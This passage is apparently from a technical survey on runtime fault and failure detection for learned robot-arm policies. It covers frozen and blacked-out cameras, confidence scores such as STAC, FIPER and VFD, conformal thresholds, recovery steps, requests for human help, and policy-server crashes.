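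Detecting such faults requires a second source of information. *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* (2019) describes a small rover whose monitor compares one line of a depth camera's image with a laser scan of the same area. In the demonstration, an operator drove the rover towards a wall, and an obstacle appeared in front of it for a few seconds to test how the sensors' different delays affected the comparison. Two working sensors can briefly disagree when something moves, so the monitor needs some tolerance in both distance and time, and it will miss errors smaller than that tolerance. A disagreement also doesn't reveal which sensor is wrong, but this matters little when the robot only has to decide whether to stop.

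### Blackout and freezing compared

Suh and colleagues compared camera blackout with freezing in LIBERO to test whether both faults simply make the robot fail its task. They trained π0.5 and GR00T with and without proprioception, then made either the scene camera or the wrist camera fail while the other kept working. The fault began either with the policy's first image or shortly after the gripper had closed. The comparison of physical effects used 150 episodes per condition, with 15 starting positions for each of ten tasks.

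A non-target object counted as disturbed if it stayed more than 2 centimetres from its original position for six samples in a row. Sustained force meant a contact force above 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms, for at least five consecutive samples at 20 samples per second. The table gives percentages of episodes for π0.5 with proprioception and a fault present from the start.

| Input | Task success | Other objects disturbed | Sustained force | Joint speed limit exceeded |
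|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

The robot usually failed without doing much damage when its wrist camera was black, but when the camera was frozen it always failed, and in more than a third of episodes it pressed hard against something. The arm touched objects other than its target in 19.5% of time steps with the camera frozen, compared with 1.4% with it black. GR00T showed the same pattern, with its joints exceeding their speed limits in 82.0% of episodes when the wrist camera was frozen and 3.3% when it was black.

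The difference in force is more likely to come from the direction of π0.5's movement commands, and how long the policy kept repeating them, than from their size. Size may be part of the explanation for the scene camera, since blackout reduced the average command size from 0.76 to 0.58 in the policy's own units, while freezing left it at 0.71. For the wrist camera, the average was 0.67 under blackout and 0.65 under freezing, so size can't account for the difference.

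The results depended heavily on when the camera failed. When the wrist camera failed only after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still succeeded in 77.3% of episodes under blackout and 69.3% under freezing, because the policy needed that camera mainly for grasping. Freezing the scene camera at that point still reduced success to 6.7%, presumably because the robot needed it to find where to put the object.

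A separate test supports this explanation for π0.5. The researchers gave it a current image from one camera and a ten-frame-old image from another, then recorded which camera its action agreed with. The action agreed with the scene camera in 61.5% of cases while π0.5 was carrying an object, and in 23.0% to 41.5% at other stages. GR00T's action agreed with the wrist camera more often at every stage, but freezing the scene camera after the grasp also hurt its performance badly, so the test doesn't fully explain the effects of freezing a camera.

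Without proprioception, both policies dropped objects more often when the wrist camera went black than when it froze. When the fault began after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of episodes under blackout and 6.7% under freezing. For GR00T, the rates were 42.7% and 6.7%. Blackout made the policies alternate between opening and closing the gripper, which would explain the drops. With proprioception, the drop rates under blackout were 4.0% for π0.5 and 6.7% for GR00T, too close to the rates under freezing to establish a difference.

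Proprioception helped far less when the camera image froze. When the wrist camera was frozen from the start, success stayed near zero with or without proprioception, and π0.5 touched other objects more often with it (19.5% of steps) than without it (12.6%). A frozen image shows the arm in a place it has already left, which contradicts the joint readings, while a black image does not conflict with them. Training included no such conflicts, so the policies had not learned to favor the joint readings over the image. However, each version of each policy was trained only once, and some of these differences could change with another run.

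### Why a frozen picture causes trouble late

An image is still correct at the moment it freezes, so the policy computes the same command it would have computed anyway. The error grows only as the robot and the objects move away from where the image shows them.

In a much simplified model, a policy moves the hand towards a mug at a speed proportional to the distance measured from camera images, v = k·d, with k = 1 per second and a starting distance of 0.3 metres. With live images, the measured distance shrinks as the hand approaches, so the hand slows down and has travelled 0.3·(1 − e⁻ᵗ) metres after t seconds. If the image freezes at the start, the measured distance stays at 0.3 metres, so the hand keeps its starting speed and travels 0.3·t metres in the same time.

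After a tenth of a second, the two hands are less than 2 millimetres apart. After one second, the hand with live pictures has moved 19 centimetres and slowed to 0.11 metres per second, while the hand with frozen pictures reaches the mug at the full 0.3 metres per second. After two seconds, the hand with frozen pictures would be 30 centimetres past the mug, unless it had hit something or a joint had reached its limit.

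Measurements by Suh and colleagues are consistent with this. They used cosine similarity to compare the direction of each movement command with that of the command from a normal run that began in the same state. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. For policies with proprioception and a frozen wrist camera, the median was 0.99 to 1.00 over the first 20 steps (one second) and between −0.10 and 0.07 over steps 50 to 79. By then a normal run has moved on to a later part of the task, while the policy with the frozen image may still be sending commands to reach for an object, as if the robot had never moved.

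When the fault began after the gripper had closed, freezing caused more joint-speed violations in π0.5 than blackout did, but only after the first 50 steps. A check that detects a repeated picture within half a second therefore has a good chance of stopping the arm before the worst of the motion. Detecting the fault from the commands alone is much harder, because for the first second they are nearly identical to good ones.

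### Trials on real arms

Suh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with π0.5 on a WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition and faults present from the start. The policy with proprioception succeeded in all ten trials with normal images, nine with the scene camera black, five with it frozen, and none with the wrist camera black or frozen. Two of the nine successes with the scene camera black involved contact with something other than the block. Without proprioception, the policy failed every trial in which the scene camera was black or frozen.

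The trials confirm how much the policy depends on the wrist camera, but they don't confirm the most worrying simulation results. Freezing did not consistently bring the joints closer to their limits, possibly because the real controller capped the size of each step and kept the joints at least one degree inside their hard limits. The published measurements from the arm cover contact, drops and distance to the joint limits, but not force or excessive joint speed, so the 36% rate of sustained force under wrist freezing comes only from simulation. With ten trials per condition, even ten successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%.

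*LIBERO-VPro* includes 200 trials on a Franka Research 3 arm, and they contradict one of the WidowX results. When the scene camera's image was black, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials on the WidowX. On the Franka, it succeeded in none of ten trials at picking up and placing an object, and in one of ten at the simpler task of moving an object across the table. Differences in the task, the training data and the use of proprioception could each explain this. The fact that one copy of a model works with one camera therefore doesn't show that another copy will.

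The Franka trials also show that the effect of a late image depends on the task. When the scene image arrived one planning cycle late, π0.5 dropped from ten successes to two at picking and placing, but still succeeded in all ten trials of the simpler task. LaWAM, which predicts future scene states as well as actions, dropped from eight successes to three on one task and four on the other.

Policies handle short interruptions better than stale images. In simulation, the six policies in *LIBERO-VPro* succeeded in 68% to 86% of episodes when images were temporarily black or noisy, compared with 17% to 35% when one camera's images were stale. It makes sense for the robot to tolerate a few bad images before stopping, with the limit set by how far the arm can move in the meantime. Stopping for every lost image would cause many false stops for little benefit.

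### Checking pictures against motion

Comparing pictures with each other can reveal that they have stopped changing, but not whether they should have changed. A still picture is correct when the arm is waiting. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, built a runtime monitor that uses the robot's motion to tell these cases apart. It works alongside the policy without retraining it, and goes through the following steps each time the policy asks for a new action chunk:

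1. It computes the position of the hand from the joint readings, and uses the last action to predict where the hand is going. With the camera's calibration, it converts both into a point and a path in the image.
2. It searches the image for the gripper by comparing small patches and looking for areas that have moved.
3. It compares the prediction with the image. The gripper should be near the predicted point, and the movement in the image should have the predicted direction and size. The joints should also have moved as the action required.
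4. It checks freshness by looking at the timestamp, at any expected motion that is missing, and at how closely the picture matches earlier ones. If the best match is a few frames old, the difference gives an estimate of the delay.
5. It combines the results into one risk score between 0 and 1, and uses the pattern of disagreement to classify the fault.
6. It chooses a response. For a short delay, it shifts the image towards the predicted position and checks the policy's new actions before the robot executes them. For a picture that stays frozen, it stops trying to repair the input and stops the arm.

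The risk score is

R = clip(β·r̄ + (1 − β)·r + p_cam + p_lag + p_cal, 0, 1)

where r is the current inconsistency and r̄ is its running average. The three added terms are penalties for an unavailable camera, an estimated delay and a calibration error, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The running average prevents one odd picture from dominating the score, while strong evidence of a frozen picture can trigger a stop immediately.

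To stop the arm, the monitor may first reverse the last movement by one small step. It then sets the arm's motion to zero and repeats the previous gripper command, so an arm carrying a mug would keep holding it.

Yu and colleagues tested the monitor on the policy π0 in LIBERO, freezing both cameras in 2,000 episodes. Every episode ended in what they call timely safe failure, meaning the robot came to a final stop within set limits on time and motion. On average, the robot executed 2.0 more steps after the monitor detected the fault, compared with 259.2 without the hold and the safe-failure response. The policy alone completed 3.05% of the episodes and failed in the rest without any protection.

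The two-step count starts when the robot detects the fault, not when the picture froze. A robot that took a second to detect the fault would score the same as one that took a tenth of a second, so the result doesn't show whether the robot responds promptly.

The paper also tests a simpler rule, called "timestamp-only" although it also checks for repeated images. It stops the arm when images are too old or repeat, and lets it continue when fresh ones arrive. When the images froze, the rule held the arm still at 96.55% of the policy's requests but never reached a final stopped state, so all 2,000 episodes counted as unprotected failures. That label exaggerates the physical danger, since an arm that is almost always still does little harm. The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't end the task or call a person, and the arm can start again by itself.

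The simple rule did worst when the pictures were only late. With both cameras three frames behind, π0 completed 76.2% of episodes without protection and 86.0% with ActFovea, but none with the simple rule, because the pictures never became fresh enough for the rule to let the arm continue. ActFovea doesn't seem to cause many false stops. On undisturbed runs, the policy succeeded in 93.8% of episodes with it and 93.0% without it, although a success rate doesn't measure short, unnecessary pauses.

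The faults tested were favourable to the monitor. Both cameras froze together, so neither view matched the robot's motion, and they stayed frozen until the end, so there was never a reason to start again. Suh and colleagues found severe effects when a single camera froze. In that case the monitor would have to weigh a live view against a frozen one. A frozen wrist camera could be particularly hard to detect, because the fingers stay in nearly the same part of its image wherever the arm goes and only the background changes.

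The monitor has also not been tested on intermittent freezing, such as a loose cable might cause. It releases its hold after enough fresh pictures, so it might repeatedly stop and restart the arm. It also relies on correct joint readings and camera calibration, which a simulator provides perfectly. If a joint sensor on a real arm read 3 degrees too high, the predicted gripper position would be wrong, and the monitor could stop the robot and report a camera fault even though the camera was working.

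## Low confidence and how it is measured

A robot can receive sharp, current images with correct timestamps, pass the sensor checks, and still be about to fail. For example, the mug may be clear glass when every mug in training was ceramic, or the gripper may have nudged it into a position that no demonstration included. The evidence of a likely failure is then in how the policy processes the scene and which actions it proposes. A confidence score condenses this evidence into one number. Most papers instead compute a score that rises as failure becomes more likely, and a runtime monitor raises an alarm when that score crosses a threshold.

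### Unfamiliar, undecided or likely to fail

People use "low confidence" to mean that the input is unfamiliar, that there are several good actions to choose from, or that the policy has a high chance of failing the task. These conditions often occur together, but each can occur alone.

A new tablecloth makes the camera image unfamiliar, but a policy that relies mainly on the mug's appearance still picks the mug up. A wet mug looks much like a dry one, so the policy uses the grasp that works on a dry one, and the mug slips out of the fingers. The task fails even though the input was familiar and the policy had one clear plan.

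Demonstrations often contain several good actions for the same situation, because people do tasks in different ways. Suppose a teapot stands between the arm and the mug, and half the demonstrators went round it on the left and half on the right. A generative policy draws its actions at random from a learned distribution, so if it computes many action chunks from the same image, about half go left and half go right. The chunks differ widely even though they all lead to the mug.

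Standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, handles this case badly. If the two routes pass 10 centimetres to either side of the teapot, the sampled positions have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the policy can't detect a clear glass mug and scatters its paths evenly across the same 20 centimetres, including through the teapot, the standard deviation is only 20/√12, or about 5.8 centimetres. A monitor with a stopping threshold between these values would stop the robot in the first case, where both routes are good, and let it continue in the second, where it may hit the teapot.

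Entropy ranks the two cases correctly. It measures how evenly the samples fill a set of bins:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples in bin i. With bins 1 centimetre wide, the two routes fill two bins equally, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The scattered paths fill 20 bins and give log₂ 20, about 4.3 bits.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) bases one of its scores on this argument. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, reports experiments in which spread was a poor indicator of failure. In Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, successful and failed runs could both show high variance. In a task where two simulated robots close a box, a variance score detected only 26% of failures.

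Entropy still does not measure the probability of failure. For the wet mug, the policy's grasps are tightly clustered, so their entropy is near zero, but they all fail.

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the data themselves, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. Demonstrators choosing different sides of the teapot creates aleatoric uncertainty, while the clear glass mug is a case of epistemic uncertainty. More demonstrations reduce epistemic uncertainty but won't remove aleatoric uncertainty. A monitor should mostly ignore the aleatoric kind and respond to the epistemic kind, but a single policy's samples mix the two.

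### Comparing one action chunk with the next

STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency) compares successive action chunks where they overlap. A policy that predicts ten actions and executes five has already predicted the next five when it computes a new chunk. If the old chunk went left around a teapot and the new one goes right, the policy may be failing.

Comparing single samples would cause constant false alarms at the teapot, because each random draw can pick either side. STAC therefore draws a batch of chunks each time and compares the two distributions. If both batches contain the same mix of left and right, the difference is small. The score adds up these differences over the run:

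ηₜ = Σ D(old distribution, new distribution)

where D is a statistical distance computed over the time steps that both chunks cover. Adding them up makes it possible to detect an arm that jitters slightly all the time, even if no single difference is large.

The running total grows for longer in failed runs, which usually outlast successful ones because a robot stops once it finishes its task. Römer and colleagues compared a running total with a sum over a short recent window. They concluded that the running total detects failures largely by the length of the run, which improves accuracy in a test but delays the warning.

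STAC also misses many failures in which the policy consistently does the wrong thing, such as carrying the mug steadily to the wrong shelf, because successive chunks agree. It detected 44% of such failures in simulation. Agia combined STAC with GPT-4o or another general-purpose vision-language model, which receives the video so far, a task description and the elapsed time, and classifies the run as fine or failing. The combined system, Sentinel, detected 93%, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so it can catch a robot that has stalled but not one about to hit the teapot.

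In some failures, the robot moves normally but handles the wrong object, such as when it picks up the blue mug instead of the red one. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, argue that scores based on action consistency inherently cannot detect these failures. Their monitor tracks each labelled object in the camera image and compares its path and its motion relative to the other objects with expert demonstrations. They measured agreement between alarms and labelled failures with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Their simpler score reached 0.68 and 0.64 on two datasets, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 for the strongest existing method. They left out tasks with cloth or liquids because the method relies on tracking separate objects.

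### Combining unfamiliarity with action uncertainty

FIPER, the method by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the actions have high entropy. It works as follows:

1. The policy's image encoder turns the observation into a list of numbers, the same list from which the policy computes its actions.
2. Two small neural networks process that list. One has random weights that never change. Training on successful runs has taught the other to reproduce the first one's output.
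3. The difference between their outputs gives the unfamiliarity score. The outputs match closely on inputs like those in the successful runs and drift apart on others.
4. The policy generates a batch of action chunks, and the monitor adds up their entropy over the steps of the chunk.
5. The monitor sums each score over a short window of recent predictions, so one odd frame isn't enough for an alarm.
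6. It raises an alarm if both sums are above their thresholds.

The tablecloth doesn't cause an alarm, because the actions still cluster tightly. A moment of hesitation in a familiar scene doesn't either. The wet mug goes undetected because neither score rises. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms but misses some failures. Römer and colleagues suggest letting either signal alone trigger the alarm when a failure could injure someone or damage something expensive.

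### Comparing two copies of a policy

Policies such as π0.5 and SmolVLA generate actions by flow matching. The model starts from random noise and moves it in small steps until it becomes an action chunk. A neural network sets the direction and speed of each step. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger et al., 2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty by comparing these steps between two copies of a policy.

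They fine-tune the same base model twice on the same data, in a different random order each time. Where training data are plentiful, both copies learn nearly the same steps. Where data are scarce, the result depends more on chance and the copies differ. For two copies, the score, called velocity-field disagreement (VFD), is an average over steps and noise samples of

s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁(xₛ) − v₂(xₛ)‖²

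where s runs from 0 for pure noise towards 1 for a finished action, xₛ is the half-finished action at that point, and v₁ and v₂ are the velocities that the two copies compute for it. The weight s/(1 − s) comes from a formula for the statistical distance between the two action distributions, and makes differences near the end of the process count more.

This works well in the teapot example. Both copies learned from some demonstrators who went left and some who went right, so both should turn the same noise into roughly the same route. That keeps the score low even though the samples spread widely.

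The score also tracks task difficulty better than entropy does. On ten long simulated tasks, Römer and colleagues compared each task's average score, computed from its opening images, with the policy's success rate. The rank correlation between high uncertainty and low success was 0.71 for SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for FastWAM. With FIPER's entropy score, it was 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29. The negative value means that FastWAM tended to do better on tasks where the entropy score was higher.

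Running a second copy of the policy added 89 milliseconds to each prediction on the real robot, and a mug moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 4.5 centimetres in that time. A faster method adds random noise to the weights of a single policy instead of training a second one. It added only 29 milliseconds, but balanced accuracy fell from 73% to 68%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that triggered an alarm and the share of successful runs that didn't, so guessing scores 50%.

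### Detectors trained on failures

The scores above need only successful runs, while SAFE (Scalable Failure Estimation) also learns from failed ones. As described in *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), SAFE trains a small neural network on runs labelled as successes or failures. At each time step, the network uses the values in the policy's last hidden layer to estimate the risk that the run will fail. This adds very little computing time because the policy already produces those values.

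If developers collect all the runs at a tidy table, the network and its threshold no longer fit when the robot works at a cluttered one, because the values change. SAFECAST therefore adds runs with changed scenes or reworded instructions. In simulation, the researchers placed extra objects where they wouldn't get in the way, used ChatGPT to paraphrase the instructions, and had the policy perform the task again under the new conditions.

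The additions helped in all four combinations of policy and setting. On a real Franka arm with the policy π0, they raised the F1 score from 0.41 for SAFE to 0.54 for SAFECAST. F1 combines the share of failures a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Flagging every run as a failure would have scored higher, at 0.73, because most runs failed. With π0-FAST, a variant of the policy, SAFECAST reached 0.81 against 0.77 for flagging everything. These figures average over a wide range of thresholds, including very insensitive ones, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. Even so, SAFECAST isn't ready to decide when a real robot running π0 should stop.

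### Setting the threshold

Developers must choose a threshold for the score, often without any failed runs to guide them. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold using only successful runs and limits how often the monitor will interrupt a run that would have succeeded.

Suppose a developer collects 20 successful runs and accepts false alarms in at most 10% of future successful runs. The developer records the highest score from each run, then sorts the 20 scores from smallest to largest.

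If the robot's next successful run resembles the earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. With the threshold at the 19th-smallest calibration value, the new run causes a false alarm only if its score ranks 20th or 21st, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%.

It may seem more natural to use the 18th value, since 18 is 90% of 20. The new run then causes a false alarm if it takes place 19, 20 or 21, a probability of 3/21, or 14.3%, which is over the limit. The general rule for n runs and a target α is to use the value with rank

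k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, so k = 19. Rolland and colleagues use the uncorrected version and say so, describing their false-alarm level as approximate. The correction matters less as the number of runs grows.

Very few runs are not enough to guarantee a strict target. For ten runs and a 5% target, the rule gives 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, which rounds up to k = 11, but there are only ten scores. Using the highest score as the threshold gives 1/11, or 9.1%, which is the lowest rate any threshold taken from those runs can guarantee. Agia calibrated a real chair-pushing robot with ten runs at the 95th percentile, so its nominal 5% is closer to 9%.

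The 9.5% is also an average over many possible sets of 20 calibration runs. A developer has only one set, and its runs may be unusually calm, which would make the threshold too low. For continuous scores, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20% is the chance that at most one of the 20 runs falls in the top fifth of all scores. That is 0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹, or about 7%. More calibration runs reduce this risk.

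Using the highest score of each run makes the limit apply to whole runs and not to single checks.

The calculation assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. If the developer calibrates in morning light and the robot works in evening light, a new run is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. The limit may therefore not hold in unfamiliar conditions, which are the main reason for having a monitor.

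Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies only to false alarms, not to missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would also meet the limit, but would detect only about one failure in ten. Agia notes that a guarantee on detection would require failed runs for calibration too.

### Detection rates, false alarms and warning times

The table shows results for methods that learn only from successful runs. The STAC and Sentinel experiments first appeared in 2024 and are part of Agia's dissertation. The other experiments are from 2025 and 2026.

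| Detector and test | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, closing a box in simulation | 99% | 6% | 7.2 s in familiar scenes, 14.7 s in altered ones |
| Sentinel, pushing a chair with a real robot | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |
| FIPER, three simulated and two real tasks | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
| FIPER with a conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% of the time limit |
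| VFD, simulated tasks and a real arm | about 63% | 19% | about 40% of the time limit |

The VFD paper reports that its method has an average balanced accuracy of 72% and raises no alarm in 81% of successful runs. Together, these figures imply that it flags about 63% of failures. Its alarm time is also inferred, from a score that combines accuracy and speed, so it is only approximate.

The two FIPER rows differ only in the threshold. The conformal band follows the average score through a run and adds a margin wide enough for whole runs, so the false-alarm limit applies to it. The threshold that produced the 91% result uses a separate percentile at each time step, and the limit doesn't apply to it. It flagged 35% of successful runs, although the targets were between 1% and 10%. The band also exceeded its targets, flagging 16% of successful runs, but the test included successful runs in altered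 scenes, which the calibration runs did not cover. Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and threshold type that scored best across the test tasks. Making that choice requires failed runs, so a developer who has none will probably get somewhat worse results.

Good results on one task don't carry over well to another. On the chair task, STAC flagged eight of ten failures and one of ten successes. But in real-arm tests by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, on tasks such as stacking bowls with unfamiliar objects in the background, STAC and FIPER's entropy score did no better than guessing. The version of VFD that needs less compute scored 68%, 14 to 25 points above those two, which puts them between about 43% and 54%.

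Alarm times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how much time was left before something broke. A run counts as failed if the robot hasn't completed the task by the end. If the arm drops the mug after 10% of the time limit and the alarm comes at 30%, the alarm still counts as a correct and fairly early detection. Agia says that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and isn't designed to predict them. For a robot that might hurt someone, the useful figure is the time between the alarm and the harmful contact.

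### Why most alarms can be wrong

Test sets contain many failures, but a robot good enough to deploy rarely fails. Suppose 5% of runs fail, and the monitor detects 90% of those failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, the monitor flags 45 of the 50 failures and 95 of the 950 successful runs. Of its 140 alarms, 45 (32%) are correct.

At the same failure rate, FIPER's 91% detection rate and 35% false-alarm rate would make about 12% of alarms correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise that to about 83%. Reducing false alarms therefore matters more for a reliable robot than for an unreliable one. If the policy improves but the monitor doesn't, a smaller share of alarms will be correct.

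Mahato and Ren (2026) show in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* that a detector can be nearly useless in operation despite an excellent score on one measure. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 100 episodes per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the number of successful episodes from 57 to 17. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from one layer's internal values whether a failure would occur within 20 steps.

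AUROC measures the probe's quality as the probability that a randomly chosen step from just before a failure scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary step. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On failed episodes with the black rectangle, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972, while a score based on how much the actions changed under small image shifts had 0.496. When the image jittered as if the camera were shaking, the probe's AUROC was only 0.689.

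Steps just before a failure are rare, so even where the score was 0.972, average precision was only about 0.35, and under jitter it was 0.06. On undisturbed images, the probe averaged 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some of those may have been justified, because the policy failed in 43 of 100 episodes on these images, but three warnings per episode are too many for a robot in regular use.

Part of the problem comes from the threshold, not the probe. Mahato and Ren set it at the 95th percentile of scores at individual time steps, so one ordinary step in twenty exceeds it. A threshold based on each run's highest score would cause fewer warnings but miss more failures. The 0.972 also overstates how well the probe would work in new situations, because its training and test episodes started from the same object positions with the same random seed.

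### Pausing, moving a little and starting again

An alarm can trigger any of the fallbacks described earlier, but when the cause is low confidence rather than a dead camera, the robot can also try again. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) tested a sequence of three recovery steps on real arms. Its monitor compares each wrist-camera image with stored images from good runs and raises an alarm if even the closest match is too different.

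After an alarm, the robot first pauses, for four to five seconds in the first experiment. If the image is still abnormal, the arm moves about 2 centimetres to get a slightly different view. If that doesn't help, the arm returns to a starting position similar to those of earlier successful runs, and the policy begins again. Recovery time counts towards the run's time limit, so the robot can't repeat the sequence forever.

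In the first experiment, a Kinova arm had to reach a door handle while the researchers blocked the view with a hand or an object, or started the arm with the handle out of its view. It failed all 20 trials without recovery and succeeded in 15 with it. In the second, an xArm 6 controlled by Octo, a general-purpose policy, had to put a toy apple in a bowl while people covered the camera or moved the bowl. It succeeded in 12 of 25 trials without recovery and 15 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The policy succeeded in only 14 of 25 trials without any disturbance, so recovery had little room to help.

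| Recovery step | Door handle: attempts | Door handle: successes | Bowl: attempts | Bowl: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 | 37 | 3 |
| Small movement | 45 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| Return and restart | 42 | 9 | 29 | 7 |

Restarting worked most often, even though it was used only on cases the other steps hadn't solved. Pausing can help only if the scene changes by itself. In the bowl trials, each disturbance lasted five to eight seconds, so a pause of four or five seconds would often have ended too soon. A longer pause might have solved more cases without moving the arm, which is safer when its view may be blocked.

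The monitor also raised false alarms. The robot paused 48 times in 20 door-handle trials, partly because its own motion blurred the images. On a separate set of labelled images, 74% of those the monitor flagged were abnormal, and it found 82% of the abnormal ones. It missed some collisions with the handle because they look much like a normal approach from the wrist camera. A force sensor would be better suited to detecting them.

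Each recovery step depends on an assumption about the cause of the alarm. Returning to the start requires a clear path, as any retreat does, and a plan for whatever the robot is holding. Restarting doesn't help with clear glass if the policy has never learned to handle it. After one or two failed restarts, the robot should stop trying and call someone.

### When to ask a person

The simplest rule for requesting help is a timer. One baseline in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) alerts the operator if an exploring robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or has mapped no new area for 10 seconds. This rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for whether the robot is about to free itself or whether the operator can help.

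Jiang and colleagues instead trained a policy to make that decision, using records from 134 simulated missions in tunnels. It receives the robot's recent motion, its progress and a local map of obstacles, and chooses whether to carry on or request help. During training, the same network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after help. A request makes sense if the network predicts little progress alone and a lot after help. A score of the robot's own uncertainty can't show that the robot may be stuck in a place where a novice operator's suggestions usually make things worse.

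In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, the learned policy explored more efficiently than the timer and made more progress per alert. It also reduced operators' workload and helped novices without slowing experts down.

But the training signal could teach a robot to ask for help too often. An alert followed by an operator's action and some progress earns between 6 and 11 points, while progress without help earns 1. The robot gets the higher reward even if it would have freed itself anyway, because the calculation compares its situation before and after the help without accounting for what would have happened otherwise. A fairer test would randomly withhold help in some cases where waiting is safe and compare the outcomes.

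Asking for help also depends on someone being free to answer. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in parts of San Francisco where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The taxis can cross a junction on their own when its lights are out, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe. According to Waymo, the power cut caused a spike in these requests, answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

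Each request was reasonable by itself, but one event made many cars uncertain at once, so staffing based on the average number of requests fell short. In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, each car asks one question every two hours, and each answer takes a person 30 seconds. That keeps about two people busy, so a staff of ten is normally more than enough. During a power cut, each car needs an answer after every six minutes of driving. Ten people can answer 20 questions a minute, so they need 25 minutes to serve all 500 cars once. Each car then drives for six minutes and waits for 19, so about 380 cars are standing still at any moment.

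Even with twice the staff, each car would still wait more than six minutes for every six minutes it drives. It would help more if staff answered once for many cars, for example by confirming that the lights are out in a whole district, and if cars with a safe default used it when no answer came. The same applies to a warehouse where a change of lighting lowers every robot arm's confidence in the same minute. Developers can estimate the load before deployment by replaying such an event for the whole fleet and recording how long the last robot waits for an answer and where it stands while waiting.

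## Crashes and late answers from the policy software

A policy with low confidence still returns actions, but if the program running it crashes or hangs, the robot may receive none, often in the middle of a movement.

### Server and client

Developers often split the software into a server, which holds the model and computes actions, and a client, which reads the sensors, sends observations to the server and passes the returned actions to the controller. *vla.cpp* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a server, which runs eleven VLA models on several makes of processor. Each request contains camera images, the instruction and the robot's state. The response contains an action chunk or an error message. The client queues the chunk and executes its actions one at a time.

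The server and client can share a computer or communicate over a network, and the choice often depends on memory. Two of the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested didn't fit on an 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano, a computer small enough to mount on a robot. BitVLA, a compact model, did fit. Its process peaked at 2,199 MiB by the usual measure, but that measure misses some of the memory the graphics processor uses, and the whole system peaked at 6,504 MiB. A developer who checked only the first figure would greatly overestimate the free memory. When memory runs out, Linux typically kills a large process, which on this machine could well be the policy server.

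The split helps with safety because if the server crashes, the client keeps running and can start a fallback. When the policy runs inside the control program, a crash in the policy can also crash the control program.

### Four ways to lose the policy

| Event at the server | What the client receives | What an unprotected arm does |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A closed connection or, over a network, possibly nothing | Finishes its queue, then holds or repeats the last command |
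| Hang | Nothing, on a connection that still looks healthy | The same |
| Late answer | A valid chunk based on an old picture | Makes a motion meant for an earlier scene |
| Restart | Normal answers, possibly without any memory of the task | May start the task again with the mug in its gripper |

A failure is easiest to handle when the server returns an error message, because the client can detect the problem immediately. When no reply arrives, the client can't at first distinguish a crashed server from a slow one.

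When the queue runs out, the arm's behaviour depends on the kind of command it was following. If the last command was a position, the motors drive the hand there and hold it, which is usually harmless unless the position lies slightly inside the table. If the last command was a velocity and the controller keeps applying it, the mug keeps moving at 0.5 metres per second until it hits something or a joint reaches its limit.

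Late answers can cause trouble long after the delay has ended. Suppose the client gives up on a request after half a second, stops the arm and sends a new request. The server then finishes the first request and sends its answer. A client that matches answers to requests only by their order will treat the late answer as the answer to the second request. From then on, every chunk is one request out of date, even though the server is fast again and answers seem to arrive on time.

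The problem is harder to avoid when the arm moves while the server computes. Gao and colleagues note that such designs need a way to decide when new observations should replace an earlier action sequence.

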